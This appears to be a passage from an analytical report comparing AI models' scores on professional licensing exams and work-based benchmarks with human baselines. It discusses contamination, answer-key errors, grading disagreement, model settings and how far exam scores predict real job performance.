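Fine-tuning worked partly because the training data was so close to the test. On each paper, 40 of the 50 questions come straight from the question banks. Hwang and colleagues removed from the training set every bank question whose text matched one on the 14 papers, but five questions per paper are altered versions of bank questions, and the originals could remain. Human candidates revise from the same banks, so this isn't cheating, but the 23.7 points measure exam preparation as well as knowledge of reactors.

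Fine-tuning can help a model mainly on the topics its practice questions cover. On the March 2015 exam for boiling water reactors, the unmodified model scored 48%, close to its average for that type of reactor. The fine-tuned model scored 64%, almost 11 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues infer that the practice questions covered that exam's topics poorly.

The study only partly supports the scarcity account. The exams test general principles such as thermodynamics, which many textbooks cover, and leave out each plant's own procedures, which are the scarce documents. The unmodified model also scored 71% on questions with a figure but only 47% on those without. Figures are more common in questions about components than in those about reactor theory, so the gap may reflect the topics, but it's hard to explain by missing documents alone. If missing facts were the main problem,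 the handbooks that the NRC recommends for exam preparation should have raised the score by more than 10 to 13 points.

### With the rule in front of it

Retrieval can fail because the search finds the wrong page. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removed the search step by giving models the knowledge each question requires.

In one study, researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks, including KMMLU-Pro. About half of the KMMLU-Pro questions only require recalling a fact or rule, while the rest require applying a rule to a case. In the hardest of these, two or more rules seem to fit, and the candidate must decide which one governs, as when a general deadline and an exception both look relevant. Nearly three quarters of the hardest questions across the three benchmarks came from KMMLU-Pro.

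GPT-5.4 classified the causes of 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models, based on the models' reasoning. On the recall questions, 70% of the errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge and 21% from misapplying knowledge the model had. On the other questions, the two causes were about equally common. Accuracy was 88.5% on questions that state the link between rule and case, but 60% on those with competing rules.

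The harder questions might also need more obscure knowledge, so Kim and colleagues built a test that controlled for this. A model listed the rules behind each of 165 existing questions, then wrote 287 new questions that needed the same rules but more judgement. Human annotators checked them. For the three Korean models, the share of errors due to misapplied knowledge rose from 37% on the original questions to 77% on the new ones, and the models still made such errors when given the rules along with the question.

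This shows that looking things up will not fix everything. The 77% doesn't apply to real exams, though, because Kim and colleagues started from questions that at least two of the three models had got wrong, and kept a new question only if a weaker model also failed it. They were looking for questions on which knowing the rule isn't enough.

### Indian law, in English

India is a useful test of the idea that law is hard for models because it is local. Indian law is as specific to its country as Korean law, but the higher courts write their judgments in English, and websites reproduce huge numbers of them. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,218 multiple-choice questions from two law school admission tests and the preliminary exams for two levels of the Delhi judiciary, with a quarter of a mark deducted for each wrong answer.

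Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the average top candidate on all four exams. On the Delhi Judicial Service exam, it averaged 182.5 out of 200, against 162.7 for the top candidates. DeepSeek R1 averaged 146.7, or about 79% correct if it attempted every question. R1 got 38% on the Korean bar exam.

The exams differ in difficulty, and the Indian questions come from past papers with published answers, which the models may have seen. But these differences probably don't fully explain a 40-point gap for one model. Indian law seems to be easier for models because they can learn from much more text about it, as the frequency account predicts.

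Juvekar and colleagues also tested written argument, using the exam for Advocates-on-Record, the only lawyers who may file a case in India's Supreme Court. Candidates must have practised for four years and trained for another under an existing Advocate-on-Record. Three models wrote answers to the 2023 papers, and five certified Advocates-on-Record marked them alongside the answers of that year's top candidate, without being told which were which. These are the average marks:

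| Paper | Top candidate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice and procedure | 82 | 68 | 60 | 41 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72 | 72 | 64 | 59 |
| Leading cases | 74 | 62 | 46 | 51 |

On leading cases, four of the five graders put the human ahead of Gemini by 12 to 18 points, and the fifth gave the two scripts equal marks. Juvekar and colleagues describe this result as a statistical tie, which is inconsistent with their marks.

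The marks are imprecise. One grader gave the top candidate's procedure paper 69, and another gave it 98. The graders could probably guess which scripts came from a model, because some answers opened with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record". A model could also score below the year's best candidate and still pass.

The graders mainly complained that the models left out the controlling precedent or cited a case without explaining why it mattered, padded answers with unrequested material, and wrote long general paragraphs instead of the short points expected on the exam.

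Gemini matched the top candidate in ethics, where a sound general argument can earn much of the credit. It fell behind in the two papers that require exact cases and court procedures. Much of the apparent weakness in written argument may therefore be a weakness in recall, since an essay writer has to remember the right precedent, whereas a multiple-choice question lists it among the options.

Format also mattered. Juvekar and colleagues left out the exam's fourth paper, on drafting, after a trial in which the examiner judged Gemini's draft "not evaluable". The draft broke the Supreme Court's templates for titles, parties and affidavits throughout. A lawyer's software could supply a template, so this is probably the easiest failure to fix.

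This suggests that models that pass the multiple-choice part of the Korean exams would do worse in the later stages. It cannot explain the Korean failures, because KMMLU-Pro contains no written answers.

### Korean scores in 2026

Developers of Korean models still report KMMLU-Pro scores. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (July 2026), from the Korean company Upstage, gives them alongside scores on separate benchmarks for Korean law and medicine. KMMLU-Pro's bar exam questions come from the law benchmark, and three of its medical exams come from the medical one.

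| Model | KMMLU-Pro | Korean law | Korean medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.9% | 72.8% | 94.1% |
| Solar Open 2 | 78.4% | 75.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.1% | 75.3% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.9% | 69.9% | 87.0% |
| Solar Open 1 | 64.0% | 65.5% | 84.4% |

Open-weight models have caught up with o1's score on KMMLU-Pro. In July 2025 the best open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, scored 71.3%, well behind o1's 78.1%. A year later two open-weight models scored slightly higher than o1 had. The closed models in Upstage's table are small, cheap versions, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably do better. Part of the improvement could come from contamination, because the questions and answers have been available for download since 2025.

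Every model in the table scored at least 17 points lower in law than in medicine. Solar Open 2 scored 10 points higher than its predecessor in law and 8.6 points higher in medicine, so the gap narrowed only from 18.9 points to 17.5.

Upstage reports average scores but not how many exams each model passed. In 2025, models that averaged 73% to 78% passed between 9 and 12 of the exams, so Solar Open 2 would probably pass about as many. No model met every subject minimum in the judicial scrivener and accountancy exams in 2025, and we can't tell from an average whether any model does now.

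Questions with images remain hard for models, and Hong and colleagues had to drop many of them. On *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean questions that combine text and images, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in April 2026, at 52.4%. Larger models did consistently better, while extended reasoning gave smaller and less consistent gains. The best Korean-focused open-weight model scored 27.6%, against 42.1% for the best open-weight model overall, so extra training in Korean did not make up for weaker general ability.

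## How should a model's score be compared with a human specialist's?

The gap between a model's score and a human's depends heavily on whether the baseline is the pass mark, the average candidate or a specialist.

### Spain's 2026 exam for specialist training

Doctors in Spain take the Médico Interno Residente (MIR) exam to compete for publicly funded specialty training posts. It has 200 scored questions with four options each, and the 2026 exam offered 9,276 places in medicine. In *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026) gave the 2026 exam to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic two days after its release.

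They also obtained two human scores. One came from 51 doctors who teach at AMIR, an academy that prepares candidates for the exam, and who worked without books, web searches or AI. The other was the average of several thousand real candidates who volunteered their answer sheets through an app.

| | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, best run | 199 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, best run | 198 | 2 |
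| Claude Opus 4.5, best run | 195 | 5 |
| AMIR teachers | 194 | 6 |
| Average candidate | 131 | 69 |

GPT-5.2 was 34 percentage points ahead of the average candidate but only 2.5 points ahead of the teachers. Its lead over the teachers looks larger when measured in errors, because the model made one mistake and the teachers made six. The error count matters more to someone who relies on the answers, but it is unstable near the top of the scale, where one more mistake would have doubled GPT-5.2's total.

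95% confidence intervals help to judge a gap this small. Wilson's formula, which suits scores near 100%, gives 97.2% to 99.9% for 199 correct answers out of 200 and 93.6% to 98.6% for 194, so the ranges overlap.

McNemar's test suits this comparison better, because the model and the teachers answered the same questions. It uses only the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong, and gives the probability that coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. If the teachers got GPT-5.2's one missed question right, there are seven such questions, split six to one, and the probability is one in eight. If the teachers missed that question too, the split is five to nothing and the probability is one in sixteen. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when this probability is below one in twenty, so this exam does not establish that GPT-5.2 knows more than the teachers.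 The gap between GPT-5.2 and the average candidate is far too large to be chance.

Carpio Salmerón and colleagues ran no significance tests and warn readers not to rank models with close scores. Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, used both Wilson intervals and McNemar's test on 209 questions for Japanese kidney specialists. Even with 793 Japanese medical questions, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found no significant difference between the best and worst of four models, which scored 1.6 points apart.

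The 199 is also the highest score in 16 runs by models from the three companies. Seven runs scored higher than the teachers, two tied and seven scored lower. Six of the runs were by GPT-5.2, and they averaged about 196.

The teachers' score of 194 is probably a joint result, such as the majority's choice on each question. They got all 24 image questions right both with and without the images, and an average over 51 people is unlikely to be perfect twice. A typical member of the group might have scored lower alone. These doctors also teach the exam for a living, and Carpio Salmerón and colleagues note that they do not represent practising physicians in general. A cardiologist who last revised obstetrics 15 years ago would very probably get more than six questions wrong. GPT-5.2 therefore almost certainly outscores the ordinary specialist on this exam, but nobody has measured by how much.

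The average candidate's score is also an unreliable baseline, because it depends on what candidates have at stake. When the first results of Brazil's new national exam for final-year medical students came out in January 2026, the journalist Andrade reported that 33% of the 39,000 students had scored below the minimum for proficiency. But students don't have to pass the exam to graduate, so some may not have tried as hard as a Spanish doctor competing for a post.

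### A pass mark used as an expert's score

Evaluators without a human score often compare models with the exam's pass mark instead, and some call that mark expert level. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested models on questions from computer-security certificates and set a "human expert baseline" of 80%. They describe 80% as both the typical pass mark for exams such as those of the networking company Cisco and the minimum competency expected of a certified professional. Several top models met or exceeded it on the Cisco questions, and the researchers concluded that frontier models had reached human expert level in general networking and IT security.

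Judges on an Angoff panel set the pass mark by estimating how a borderline candidate would score. A model that scores 80% on an exam with an 80% pass mark has therefore matched the weakest person who would get the certificate. Experienced network engineers might score higher or lower, perhaps 95% or 75%, but none took the test.

The same baseline makes the models' failures hard to interpret. The best model scored only 62.4% on questions about products from the security company Fortinet. On ISA/IEC 62443, a set of security standards for industrial control systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%. The questions came from free websites, including ExamTopics, where Noever and Ciolino found most of theirs. Keppler and colleagues point out that users of such sites tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising. An official pass mark applies to a whole exam, including its easy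 questions, so people who hold the Fortinet certificate might also score below 80% on these questions.

Keppler and colleagues also made a harder version of the benchmark by removing every question that at least two of three small models got right, about half of the total. An 80% pass mark is even less meaningful on that version.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over human baselines began on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4 scored 298, and most of those states require 270 to pass.

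In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of OpenAI's top 10% figure. He explains that OpenAI cited no source and that the body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The researchers who had run the simulated exam mentioned a percentile chart in a footnote to an early draft but did not name it. The best match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

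Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than people taking it for the first time. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile. Even the July group includes people on a second or third attempt, who make up roughly 23% of July candidates nationally.

Martínez therefore estimated how first-time candidates score. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice first-timers' average multiple-choice score, and derived the spread from New York's pass rate and pass mark. To compare GPT-4 with people who went on to become lawyers, he then removed everyone who scored below 270.

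| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract gives 48th for the bottom-left figure, but 45th fits the rest of the paper better. If GPT-4's score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile of first-timers and their mean is 287.6, the standard deviation is about 34 points, and about 30% of them score below 270. GPT-4 would then outscore 32 of the 70 in every 100 who score 270 or above, or 46%.

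The 15th percentile for written work is probably a little too low. Martínez excluded everyone whose written score was below 135, including some people who passed because they did well on the multiple-choice half.

Martínez also doubted GPT-4's written score. The original researchers were lawyers, but they did not report using a scoring guide or having any training in marking bar exams. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland publishes, whose marks are unknown. They knew which essays were GPT-4's, though independent lawyers who marked blinded samples gave them the same marks or higher. If the written score was nine points too high, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time test takers. Its pass was still fairly safe, because its overall score was 28 points above the requirement.

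The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. That seems right. The 90th percentile may well be accurate for February candidates, but hardly anyone who read "the top 10% of test takers" would have pictured a group in which most people had already failed. Even the 45th percentile compares GPT-4 with people who had just qualified, not with practising lawyers.

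### Blind marking in Thailand and India

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote new questions on commercial law, so no model could have seen them. Forty-two law students and practitioners preparing for the bar wrote their essays by hand in three hours. Eight models also answered the questions and were told to write like a student. The researchers copied the models' essays into the same kind of booklet, shuffled them in with the others, and didn't tell the examiners that any candidate was a model.

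The 42 humans were candidates still preparing for the exam, not specialists. The best of them scored 21 out of 30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20. On average, the models scored 13.1 and the humans 12.0. Three models (38%) and 15 humans (36%) reached the usual pass mark of 15. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count only two models, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16 in their results.

The three examiners sometimes disagreed widely, giving one essay 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The essay reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that decides the case, and the official marking rules do not specify how many points to deduct for that omission. The two best models cleared the pass mark by five points, less than the seven-point gap between examiners on this one question. In the main marking, each examiner marked one question for all 50 candidates, so who passed may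 have depended partly on which examiner marked which question.

Using models as judges would have hidden this disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models mark three disputed essays, and none was consistently as strict as the strictest examiner. Most gave marks close to those of the two lenient examiners. High agreement among model judges can therefore mean that they share one of several reasonable views.

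The size of the gap also varied by grader in India. All five graders in the study by Juvekar and colleagues gave the year's top candidate a higher total than Gemini 2.5 Pro on three written exam papers for lawyers who file cases in the Supreme Court. One grader put the margin at 9 marks out of 300, and another put it at 50.

### Leaked and faulty questions

Flawed questions can also make a score wrong. Hong and colleagues, who built the Korean benchmark KMMLU-Pro, first audited its predecessor, KMMLU. KMMLU's developers took its roughly 35,000 questions from websites where people upload past exams.

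Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o check every test question, and it found faults in 7.66% of them. Some questions gave away their answers, while others were unclear, had no proper answer or contained garbled notation. Models scored higher on questions that gave away their answers than on questions without faults, and lower on questions with the other faults. At a fault rate of 7.66%, a 200-question exam would have about 15 faulty questions, three times the gap between GPT-5.2's score and the Spanish teachers'.

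Hong and colleagues checked KMMLU for contamination by searching for runs of words it shares with FineWeb2, a public collection of web text for training models. The search flagged 1.88% of the questions. They also found that 5.46% of the test questions overlapped with KMMLU's own training set, which developers may legitimately train on.

The 1.88% probably understates how many questions models have seen, because FineWeb2 is only one collection and a search for matching words misses paraphrases and translations. But a model has not necessarily memorised every flagged question, since a question that appears once among billions of pages may have no effect on it.

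The same search found no matches between FineWeb2 and the recent official exam papers in KMMLU-Pro, which Hong and colleagues plan to replace every year. But new papers give protection only until developers train models on text from after the exam. The Spanish study had the strongest protection, because Carpio Salmerón and colleagues ran the models within two days of the release. They note that the new questions probably still resemble those of earlier years, which helps models that have read the old papers as well as candidates who have practised on them.

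### Rewording the questions

Researchers can check whether a model has memorised the answers to an old exam by changing the questions and seeing whether its score drops. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, tested 60 models on 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board. The pass mark is 65%, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30.

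For each of these two models, they chose about 87 questions that it had answered correctly and changed them in six ways:

- They replaced words with synonyms.
- They added one irrelevant sentence.
- They added several irrelevant sentences.
- They reordered the options.
- They added irrelevant options.
- They replaced all the options with irrelevant ones and added "none of the above".

A certified tester checked that the changed questions kept their meaning. GPT-5 got 93.6% of the 515 right, and Gemini got 91.5%. The "none of the above" version caused the most trouble. Ul Haq and Cabot report 36% and 18% for it, but these are shares of each model's errors (12 of GPT-5's 33 and 8 of Gemini's 44). The error rates on that version were roughly 14% for GPT-5 and 9% for Gemini.

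This design can only lower a score, because it leaves out the questions that the model first got wrong but might get right if they were reworded. The model would also have lost some correct answers without rewording, since GPT-5 does not always give the same answer twice. Asking the unchanged questions again would have shown how many.

Even if memorisation explained all of GPT-5's losses, its overall accuracy would fall only from 84% to about 79%. But the same proportional loss would make it fail its two weakest exams, on which it scored 66.2% (testing games) and 67.5% (testing gambling machines).

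A harsher test from medicine produced much larger drops. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from a medical benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them.

| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop in points |
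| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns more than their scores suggest. The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell the least, which fits that conclusion.

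But the changed question is also harder for people. A candidate who vaguely remembers the right treatment can pick it from a list, but rejecting every option requires confidence that each one is wrong. No doctors answered the changed questions, so part of the drop may be one that any test-taker would show. The sample is also small, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

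### Wrong answer keys

When many models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the official answer may be wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, Marques (2026) gave ten models the 99 valid questions of ENAMED, the exam that a third of Brazil's final-year medical students failed. Each model took it five times, with the questions and options in a different order each time.

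On question 77, about traditional health knowledge among indigenous peoples, all ten models chose B every time. The preliminary key listed D as the answer, and the exam authority later corrected it to B. Marques had already scored the models with the preliminary key, so each reported score is about one point too low. This does not affect the models' ranking but would matter in a comparison with students whom the authority marked using the corrected key.

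On eight other questions, at least three models chose the same wrong option in all five runs. The authority changed none of the official answers to these questions, and some of the models' choices look like real mistakes. One question was about a patient who had abandoned treatment for tuberculosis. Brazilian guidelines call for a culture and a test of which drugs still work, but several models chose to restart the standard drugs or repeat a rapid test. Another asked which condition makes a pregnancy high-risk. The official answer was malaria in the third trimester, but seven models chose a type of twin pregnancy.

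When several models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, that is a good reason to check the key, but weak evidence that the key is wrong. The models have learned from much of the same text, so agreement among ten of them counts for much less than agreement among ten independent doctors.

Software testing exams have more doubtful answer keys. All 60 models that Ul Haq and Cabot tested missed the same 15 questions, most of which require choosing the "best" or "most appropriate" option. In one, the candidate must choose a typical input device that is guaranteed to work with gaming devices from a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The official answer is the touch screen, which a human specialist might well miss too.

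### Model settings

A score applies to a model run with particular settings. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, each with and without an instruction to act as a specialist who prepares candidates for the exam.

| Reasoning effort | No instruction | Specialist instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 193 | 196 |
| Medium | 196 | 194 |
| High | 199 | 197 |

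The teachers' score of 194 falls inside this range, so an evaluator who tried only one setting could have reported that GPT-5.2 beat them, tied with them or lost to them. GPT-5.2 scored highest at high effort, but each figure comes from a single run, and differences of two or three questions may be due to chance. At low effort without the instruction, GPT-5.2 got two more questions right when the researchers withheld the images.

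A model's score can depend heavily on how it is run and prompted. GPT 5.2 scored 87% on teacher exams, slightly below a far smaller model, possibly because it was run with little or no reasoning. On the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 got 70.9% right when Martínez's prompt was only "Please answer the following question", and 79.5% when the prompt included detailed instructions and solved examples. That raised it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates.

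The exact version of the model matters too. Ul Haq and Cabot tested GPT-5 under its general name and under the name of its August 2025 release, which they describe as having the same parameters. On the exam about testing with generative AI, the general name scored 94.9% and the August release 71.7%, each averaged over three runs. Differences in knowledge can hardly explain that gap, and a reader who saw only one of the scores would have no reason to suspect a problem.

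Repeating a run shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how its score would change with different questions. Marques's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1 runs from 91.92% to 91.92% because the model got the same score all five times. For GPT-5, Marques's interval is 92.9% to 95.4%, while Wilson's formula, which treats the 99 questions as a sample of those the examiners might have asked, gives about 88% to 97%. An evaluator who wants to know whether GPT-5 has more medical knowledge than a group of doctors needs the wider interval.

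### What a fair comparison states

- Who the people were, whether they practise the profession, and whether their score is an average, a joint answer or a pass mark.
- Whether they answered the same questions as the model, with how much time, with which aids and with what at stake.
- When the questions became public, when the model's training data ends, and which questions the evaluators removed.
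- The exact model version, reasoning effort, prompt and tools, with the results of every run.
- Who marked the written answers, with which scoring guide, whether they knew which were the model's, and how far they disagreed.
- Which answer key the evaluators used, and whether a partly right answer earned anything.
- The number of right and wrong answers on each side, with an interval that allows for the choice of questions.

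## Does a passing score show that a model can do the work?

Examiners don't design licensing exams to predict job performance, but researchers have checked whether the scores predict it anyway, most thoroughly in medicine.

### Do people with higher scores do better work?

American doctors have to pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania. The patients were in hospital between 2017 and 2019 with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic lung disease. After adjustment for the patient's age and other illnesses, and for features of the doctor and hospital, each extra standard deviation of USMLE score went with 6% lower odds of dying in hospital. The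 95% interval runs from 1% to 11%. (A doctor one standard deviation above the average has outscored about 84% of the group.)

About 2.7% of the patients died. Six per cent lower odds would reduce that to about 2.5%, or 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (interval 0.3 to 2.9). In the same analysis, each extra year of a patient's age raised the odds by 5%, so a doctor scoring one standard deviation higher matters about as much as the patient being a year younger. That difference would add up to many lives across a whole country, but it is little help in choosing between two doctors.

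Where the doctor had studied mattered more. Patients of doctors who had studied medicine abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates. Specialty board certification had no statistically significant link with mortality, and Abulela and colleagues dropped it from their final analysis.

Every doctor in the study had passed, so it compares high passing scores with narrow ones and can't show how patients would have fared with people who failed. The researchers worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the exam's data and has an interest in showing that the scores matter. An earlier analysis put the reduction at 5.5%, but it used the same hospital records, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

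According to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, British doctors who did badly on the postgraduate exams for general practice and hospital medicine were more likely to face sanctions over their fitness to practise. Exam scores can't be assigned at random, so conscientiousness could explain both good marks and a clean record.

*Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between scores on the first two parts of the USMLE and other measures, including internship supervisors' ratings. Another study found no correlation between first-year internal medicine residents' scores on the first part and their progress on the job. Supervisors also see a doctor's work ethic and how they deal with people, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't test.

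The economist Dan Goldhaber compared North Carolina teachers' licensing scores with their pupils' progress in *Everyone's Doing It, but What Does Teacher Testing Tell Us about Teacher Effectiveness?* (2007). Some of the tests predicted pupils' results, but so loosely that any pass mark would exclude some people who would have taught well and admit some who would not. For lawyers, Robert Anderson and Derek Muller argued in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2017) that California lawyers with lower bar exam scores were more likely to face professional discipline.

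So exam scores carry some information about later work, at least among people who have qualified, and not much of it.

### Knowledge without the practice

These correlations come from people whose knowledge and experience grew together. A doctor who can answer a question about heart failure has usually also listened to the hearts of patients who have it, supervised by a more senior colleague. The exam tests only knowledge, but examiners can treat that knowledge as a sign of experience because people with the knowledge usually have the experience too. New York makes sure of this for counsellors by requiring 3,000 hours of supervised work.

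GPT-5.2 answered 199 of 200 questions correctly on the 2026 Spanish exam for doctors, with no experience of treating patients. For a model that scored three standard deviations above the average doctor, the Pennsylvania formula would predict 17% lower odds of death among its patients. That figure is not credible, because the formula describes differences among people who had all spent years working on wards, which the model has not done. The model's actual results could be better than the formula predicts, or far worse.

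A model's lack of a traineeship is no objection if it does the work as well as a specialist, in conditions like those in which specialists work. A patient needs the treatment to work, however the prescriber learned to prescribe it. Supervised hours are also only a proxy for competence, and many people complete them and still practise badly.

It seems right to judge a model by its measured performance, but that requires measuring how well it does the work, and a written exam measures something else. Skill at one task is also weaker evidence of other skills in a model than in a person. A doctor who manages pneumonia well will probably also notice that the patient is confused, or afraid of the relative at the bedside, even if no one tested for it. It isn't safe to assume the same of a model. Several models that scored above 85% on Korea's pharmacist exam failed its section on pharmacy law, a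 combination that would be rare in a fully trained pharmacist.

### Tests made from real work

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from work that professionals had already done for an employer or client. A typical exam question takes a minute and has a listed answer, whereas these tasks take a person hours, days or weeks. Each task comes with a folder of input files and ends in something like a spreadsheet, a report or a design. The model usually runs as an agent, meaning that a program lets it open files, run software and check its own output over many steps.

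The three best-known benchmarks of this kind differ mainly in where their tasks come from and who marks them. The coverage column shows how many of 55 digital fields of work each benchmark touches, using the classification in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Fields covered | Marking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | about 200 | professionals in 44 occupations | 16 | human experts |
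| Remote Labor Index | about 250 | the freelancing site Upwork | 14 | human experts |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 1,500 | projects that experts had completed | 55 | mostly scripts |

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that represent the jobs of the professionals who supplied them, who have an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and nurses, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The paper reported that the best models were approaching the experts in quality. At launch, the best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%, and models have advanced a good deal since then.

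For licensed professions, GDPval is closer to a useful test than any exam, because people who do the job decide whether the work is good. But a human has already turned the job into a well-specified task with the right files attached, which is often the hard part. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving a model more context improved its results, which suggests that the results depend a lot on the person who writes the brief. The win or tie rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A model could write better contracts than a lawyer seven times out of ten and still not be the better choice if the rest were void.

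*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human judges decide whether an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch did so on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

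That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Nothing comparable has happened on the professional exams, where the best models had little left to gain. A client who handed over ten projects could now expect about four to come back at a professional standard, but would still have to check all ten to find them. A client can check a logo at a glance, but often can't tell whether an accountant's or lawyer's work is good, which is one reason those jobs are licensed. The Index provides little direct evidence about them, since freelance sites deal mostly in work that needs no licence, such as design, media and data.

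### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam goes furthest in replacing human judges. More than 250 specialists submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Sun and colleagues rejected anything too small to count as a job, such as applying a colour filter to a video. They accepted moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, because it requires tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching.

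Scripts check most results against the expert's own finished work, within set tolerances. Many tasks give no credit unless the result first meets a requirement. For example, a cutting path for a milling machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however smooth the surface would otherwise be. Such requirements work like the minimum subject scores in a licensing exam. When only a model can judge a result, such as a rendered scene, it answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and code adds up the answers.

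Only 150 of the 1,490 tasks are public, which protects the rest from contamination. Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set as they retire old ones. They sort the public tasks into three tiers by difficulty. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each agent earned full marks in June 2026. The name in brackets is the program that ran the model.

| Agent | Easiest tier | Middle tier | Hardest tier | Overall |
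| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenClaw) | 33.6% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (OpenClaw) | 26.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (OpenClaw) | 22.4% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 13.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.5% and 93.4% on the teacher exams in EDU 1.0, but each completed only one task in seven on this benchmark. The comparison isn't quite fair because the two benchmarks cover different fields, and full marks are a harsh standard for a week's work. On the easiest tier, GPT-5.5 completed only 38.1% of tasks but averaged 64.7 out of 100 with partial credit, so many of its failures must have been near misses. On the hardest tier it averaged 11.2, far from full marks.

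The two rows for GPT-5.4 show that the program around a model can matter as much as the model, since GPT-5.4 completed nearly three times as many tasks in OpenClaw as in Codex. This is an extreme case. Sun and colleagues found that across well-built programs, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of program. Still, an agent's success can depend on software that the exam never involved, while a person who passes an exam brings the same abilities to any office.

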